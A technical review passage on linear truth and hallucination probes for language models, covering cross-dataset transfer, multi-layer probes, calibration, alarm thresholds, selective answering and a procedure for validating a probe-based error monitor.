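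How well a probe transfers also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. But when tested on long answers, trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than long-answer probes, however much trivia they were trained on. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to mark.

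### From paired statements to the model's own answers

The worst transfer result comes from a pilot by Lee and colleagues. They used the mean-difference direction from paired TruthfulQA statements to score 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B had generated (447 right, 370 wrong). The AUROC was 0.477. With this many answers the standard error is about 0.02, so the direction did no better than chance. It was also nearly orthogonal to the direction that separated right from wrong generated answers (cosine −0.095).

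Lee and colleagues compare the AUROC of 0.477 with 0.943 on paired statements, but the two figures seem to come from different probes, the higher one from the best single-layer probe. The mean-difference direction alone scored 0.815 on paired statements with the base version of Qwen, so the comparable fall is from about 0.82 to 0.48, which is still no better than chance. The pilot doesn't show how well the full probe would transfer, or how well a probe trained on the generated answers would do.

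One likely reason for the failure is that the model's own mistakes don't conflict with its predictions, as written falsehoods often do.

Probes can transfer very well between sets of paired statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities. On negated statements about Spanish translations, the probes were 96% accurate in Llama 2 13B and 99% in Llama 2 70B. A classifier trained on the same statements, but given only their wording, scored 50%.

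Probes transferred much less well between Lee and colleagues' own datasets. Even with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, a probe for Mistral 7B averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for one trained on that dataset. The probe recovers less than half of the above-chance performance, though they describe this as rapid recalibration. The cities and translations datasets cover plain facts, whereas theirs cover misconceptions, dialogue and faithfulness to a text.

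*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found both good and poor transfer in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Linear probes transferred well among five kinds of truth. But probes trained on one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five sets, meaning they ranked about 72% of true-false pairs in the wrong order. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well on all of them, and Bhatnagar and colleagues saw the same with their four question sets. In both cases the training data included the test domain, so these results don't show that a broadly trained probe will work on a new one.

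A change of format alone can make a probe fail at some layers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and tested it on statements inside chat markup. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Where the probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones, the scores shifted by an offset, so a threshold set on plain text would have been wrong in chat.

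### Whether more layers help

If a layer fails on questions in a new format, a probe that reads several layers could do better or worse than one that reads a single layer. Averaging over layers avoids relying on the failing layer alone, but it also includes failing layers in the score. A probe trained jointly on several layers may also depend on a failing layer to cancel noise in another.

The measurements are also mixed. In Suresh and colleagues' twenty transfers, a majority vote over all layers did roughly 2% worse than the single layer chosen on validation data. The best result for a joint probe is the transfer from TriviaQA to cities on Gemma 2B, where CLAP scored 0.790, against 0.723 for the best single-layer probe and 0.664 for a stacked ensemble. The ensemble had almost matched the single-layer probe on TriviaQA, so the weights it learned there seem to have hurt its performance on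 cities. However, the standard deviations were 0.04 to 0.05, and the other two methods used up to 20 tokens while CLAP used one, so the extra tokens may explain some of their lower performance.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) reports a larger advantage for a different kind of all-layer detector. The detector applies the logit lens to the attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state at each layer and keeps only the entropy of each result, which gives 84 numbers for Qwen2.5 7B. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.738 for another all-layer probe and 0.678 for Azaria and Mitchell's single-layer classifier.

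TriLens already led on familiar datasets, where it averaged 0.910 and the single-layer classifier averaged 0.767. That gap of 0.143 grew to 0.170 in transfer. Entropy may transfer well because it measures uncertainty the same way on any topic. But Yang and colleagues describe wrong answers as text forced on the model. Forcing the text would itself raise the entropy, so their result may not hold for mistakes the model makes by itself.

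Luan and colleagues trained their three-layer probe on TriviaQA, and its AUPRC fell by 5 to 16 points on two other question sets, but they did not report the same test for a single-layer probe. Overall, adding hidden states has usually changed transfer by a few hundredths or less, while switching to a new question set can lower performance by 0.2 or more. More varied training data would probably help more than extra layers. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how hallucination detectors are evaluated, reports that more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector transfer less well to new data.

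### From a score to an alarm

An alarm threshold is easier to choose if a probe's scores can be read as probabilities of error. A probe is calibrated if its scores match actual error rates, so that, for example, 30% of the answers it scores at 30% are wrong. Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual error rate.

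A probe trained on paired statements has learned from data in which half the items are errors. If errors are rarer in use, its scores will be too high. The usual correction works with odds, p/(1 − p):

corrected odds = probe's odds × (error odds in use / error odds in training)

For a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a score of 0.80 means the odds of error are 4. If 5% of answers are wrong in use, the correction multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The corrected odds are 0.21, which is a 17% chance of error. The correction assumes that scores for right answers and scores for wrong answers are each distributed as they were in training, and the transfer results show that this often fails.

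Rare errors also make most alarms false. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 5% are wrong. The probe catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right answers. It therefore flags 400 of the 500 wrong answers and 950 of the 9,500 right ones, so only 30% of its 1,350 alarms are real. The other 100 errors get through, and they make up 1.2% of the unflagged answers. In general,

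share of alarms that are real = πc/(πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of errors caught and f is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps c at 80% and f at 10%.

| Answers that are wrong | True alarms per 10,000 answers | False alarms per 10,000 answers | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
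| 35% | 2,800 | 650 | 81% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

AUROC is the same in every row, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that users can trust an alarm. When 5% of answers are wrong, half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to 4.2% and the probe still caught as many errors.

The example is also somewhat optimistic. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, catching 80% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.93. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 57%. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.854 on long answers and found 59% of the invented entities at the same false-alarm rate, which is close to this estimate.

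Small differences in AUROC can be translated into differences in false alarms in the same way. Lee and colleagues estimate that LayerMix, whose AUROC is 0.013 higher than the middle layer's, raises 15% to 20% fewer false alarms when both catch 90% of errors. Its AUROC is 0.002 higher than the best single layer's, which by the bell-curve formula would mean about 4% fewer false alarms.

### Thresholds on new data

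*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) directly tests whether a threshold carries over to a new dataset, though its probes detect harmful requests rather than factual errors. Tsatsos trained one probe for each of four models on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, and set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe requests. On OR-Bench, another prompt set, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts.

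The ranking was also worse on OR-Bench, where AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. But the immediate cause was that toxic prompts in OR-Bench received lower scores than unsafe prompts in XSTest. A probe for factual errors could have the same problem whenever a new topic shifts all the scores, although the effect could be smaller or larger.

A model update can also make a threshold unreliable. Probes normally don't transfer between unrelated models, but Tsatsos found that they could transfer from a base model to versions trained from it. On reasoning models made by distillation (further training on another model's outputs), AUROC on OR-Bench changed by −0.015 to +0.042. However, at the probes' default threshold, the share of harmless but alarming prompts that they flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%, which checking AUROC alone would not have revealed.

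*Grounding Probes* reports F1 at different error rates for answers checked against documents. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real. On test data with 34.9% errors, the default threshold of 0.5 came within 0.006 of the best possible F1. On answers from two models with error rates near 10%, F1 fell to about 0.40. Part of that fall comes from the lower error rate itself. A probe that caught 80% of errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct answers would have an F1 of 0.81 at the higher error rate and 0.59 at the lower one.

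*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) provides one encouraging result, for a probe that decides when a model should abandon a mathematics problem. The probe was trained on school problems, and its threshold was set on the same kind of problem. It did almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on them. But the paper compares the two probes at equal abstention rates, so the result mainly shows that the ranking transferred, not that the old threshold produced the intended abstention rate.

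### Selective answering

A system can withhold any answer the probe flags instead of warning the user. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Their probe, which includes small trained adapters in the language model, scored each token as the model wrote it. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and said that it didn't know. The table converts their results into answers per 1,000 questions.

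| Model | Right, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 | 71% |

Obeso and colleagues say that meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminates about half the correct ones, and conclude that the method isn't yet practical. For Llama 3.3 70B, the method removed 454 confident wrong answers but created 116 needless refusals, which are also self-knowledge errors. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, this tradeoff is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good (116/454 ≈ 0.26).

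On easier questions, the same threshold could do more harm than good. If 95% of the model's answers were right and the probe still withheld 55% of those, then out of every 10,000 answers it would withhold more than 5,000 right ones and at most 500 wrong ones.

Abstaining sacrifices fewer correct answers if the system first tries another way of answering, as in Suresh and colleagues' tests of CLAP with DoLa. Abstaining after the first alarm left 33% of all questions answered correctly and 15% answered wrongly. Trying DoLa first and abstaining only after a second alarm raised these shares to 48% and 25%. Using DoLa every time gave 49% right and 51% wrong, so adding CLAP to DoLa roughly halved the wrong answers.

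Bhatnagar and colleagues report a much better trade-off between accuracy and answers withheld for DRIFT on TriviaQA. Withholding the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%, and withholding 60% raised it to 97.7%. But elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%. It also reports an area of 0.875 under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers withheld, while the points quoted imply about 0.95. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the curve is weak evidence about the trade-off.

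### A validation procedure

The following steps test a probe in the conditions where a monitor would use it.

1. **Freeze the probe.** Fix the layers, weights, penalty, token position and rule for combining layers before looking at any test result. For *PARALLAX* (2026), researchers chose four depths, from 60% to 85% of the way through the model, before seeing any results and used them for all twelve models. The text format and numerical precision should stay fixed too. In *Grounding Probes*, an accidental mismatch in precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

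2. **Test it on held-out relations and on the model's own answers.** The test relations and their subjects should be absent from the training data. The model should generate the answers in the same format that it will use with real users.

3. **Report the results by error type.** Use the same right answers for comparison with factual errors in the narrow sense and with relational errors. A probe that catches 90% of 400 invented values and 40% of 100 wrong links still catches 80% overall. Refusals and hedged answers need their own counts.

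4. **Compare it with a tuned single layer.** Put both probes through the same transfer tests and controls for question difficulty. Compare the errors that each probe catches at the same false-alarm rate, as well as their AUROCs.

5. **Set the threshold on fresh data.** Draw a sample of answers from real use, so that errors are as common as they will be for the monitor. To allow 10% false alarms, score 1,000 right answers and place the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 errors, or 5,000 marked answers if 5% are wrong. The marking also has to be very accurate. If a judge mislabels 5% of both right and wrong answers, half the answers it marks wrong will be right, and a probe that really catches 80% of errors will appear to catch 45%. It is therefore worth having a person check every answer that the judge marks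 wrong.

6. **Repeat the tests after each model update.** A new version of the model, a new system prompt or a change in numerical precision can move the scores. If the AUROC holds on newly generated answers for every error type, a new threshold may be enough. If it falls, the probe needs retraining, and the new probe has to go through the whole procedure again.
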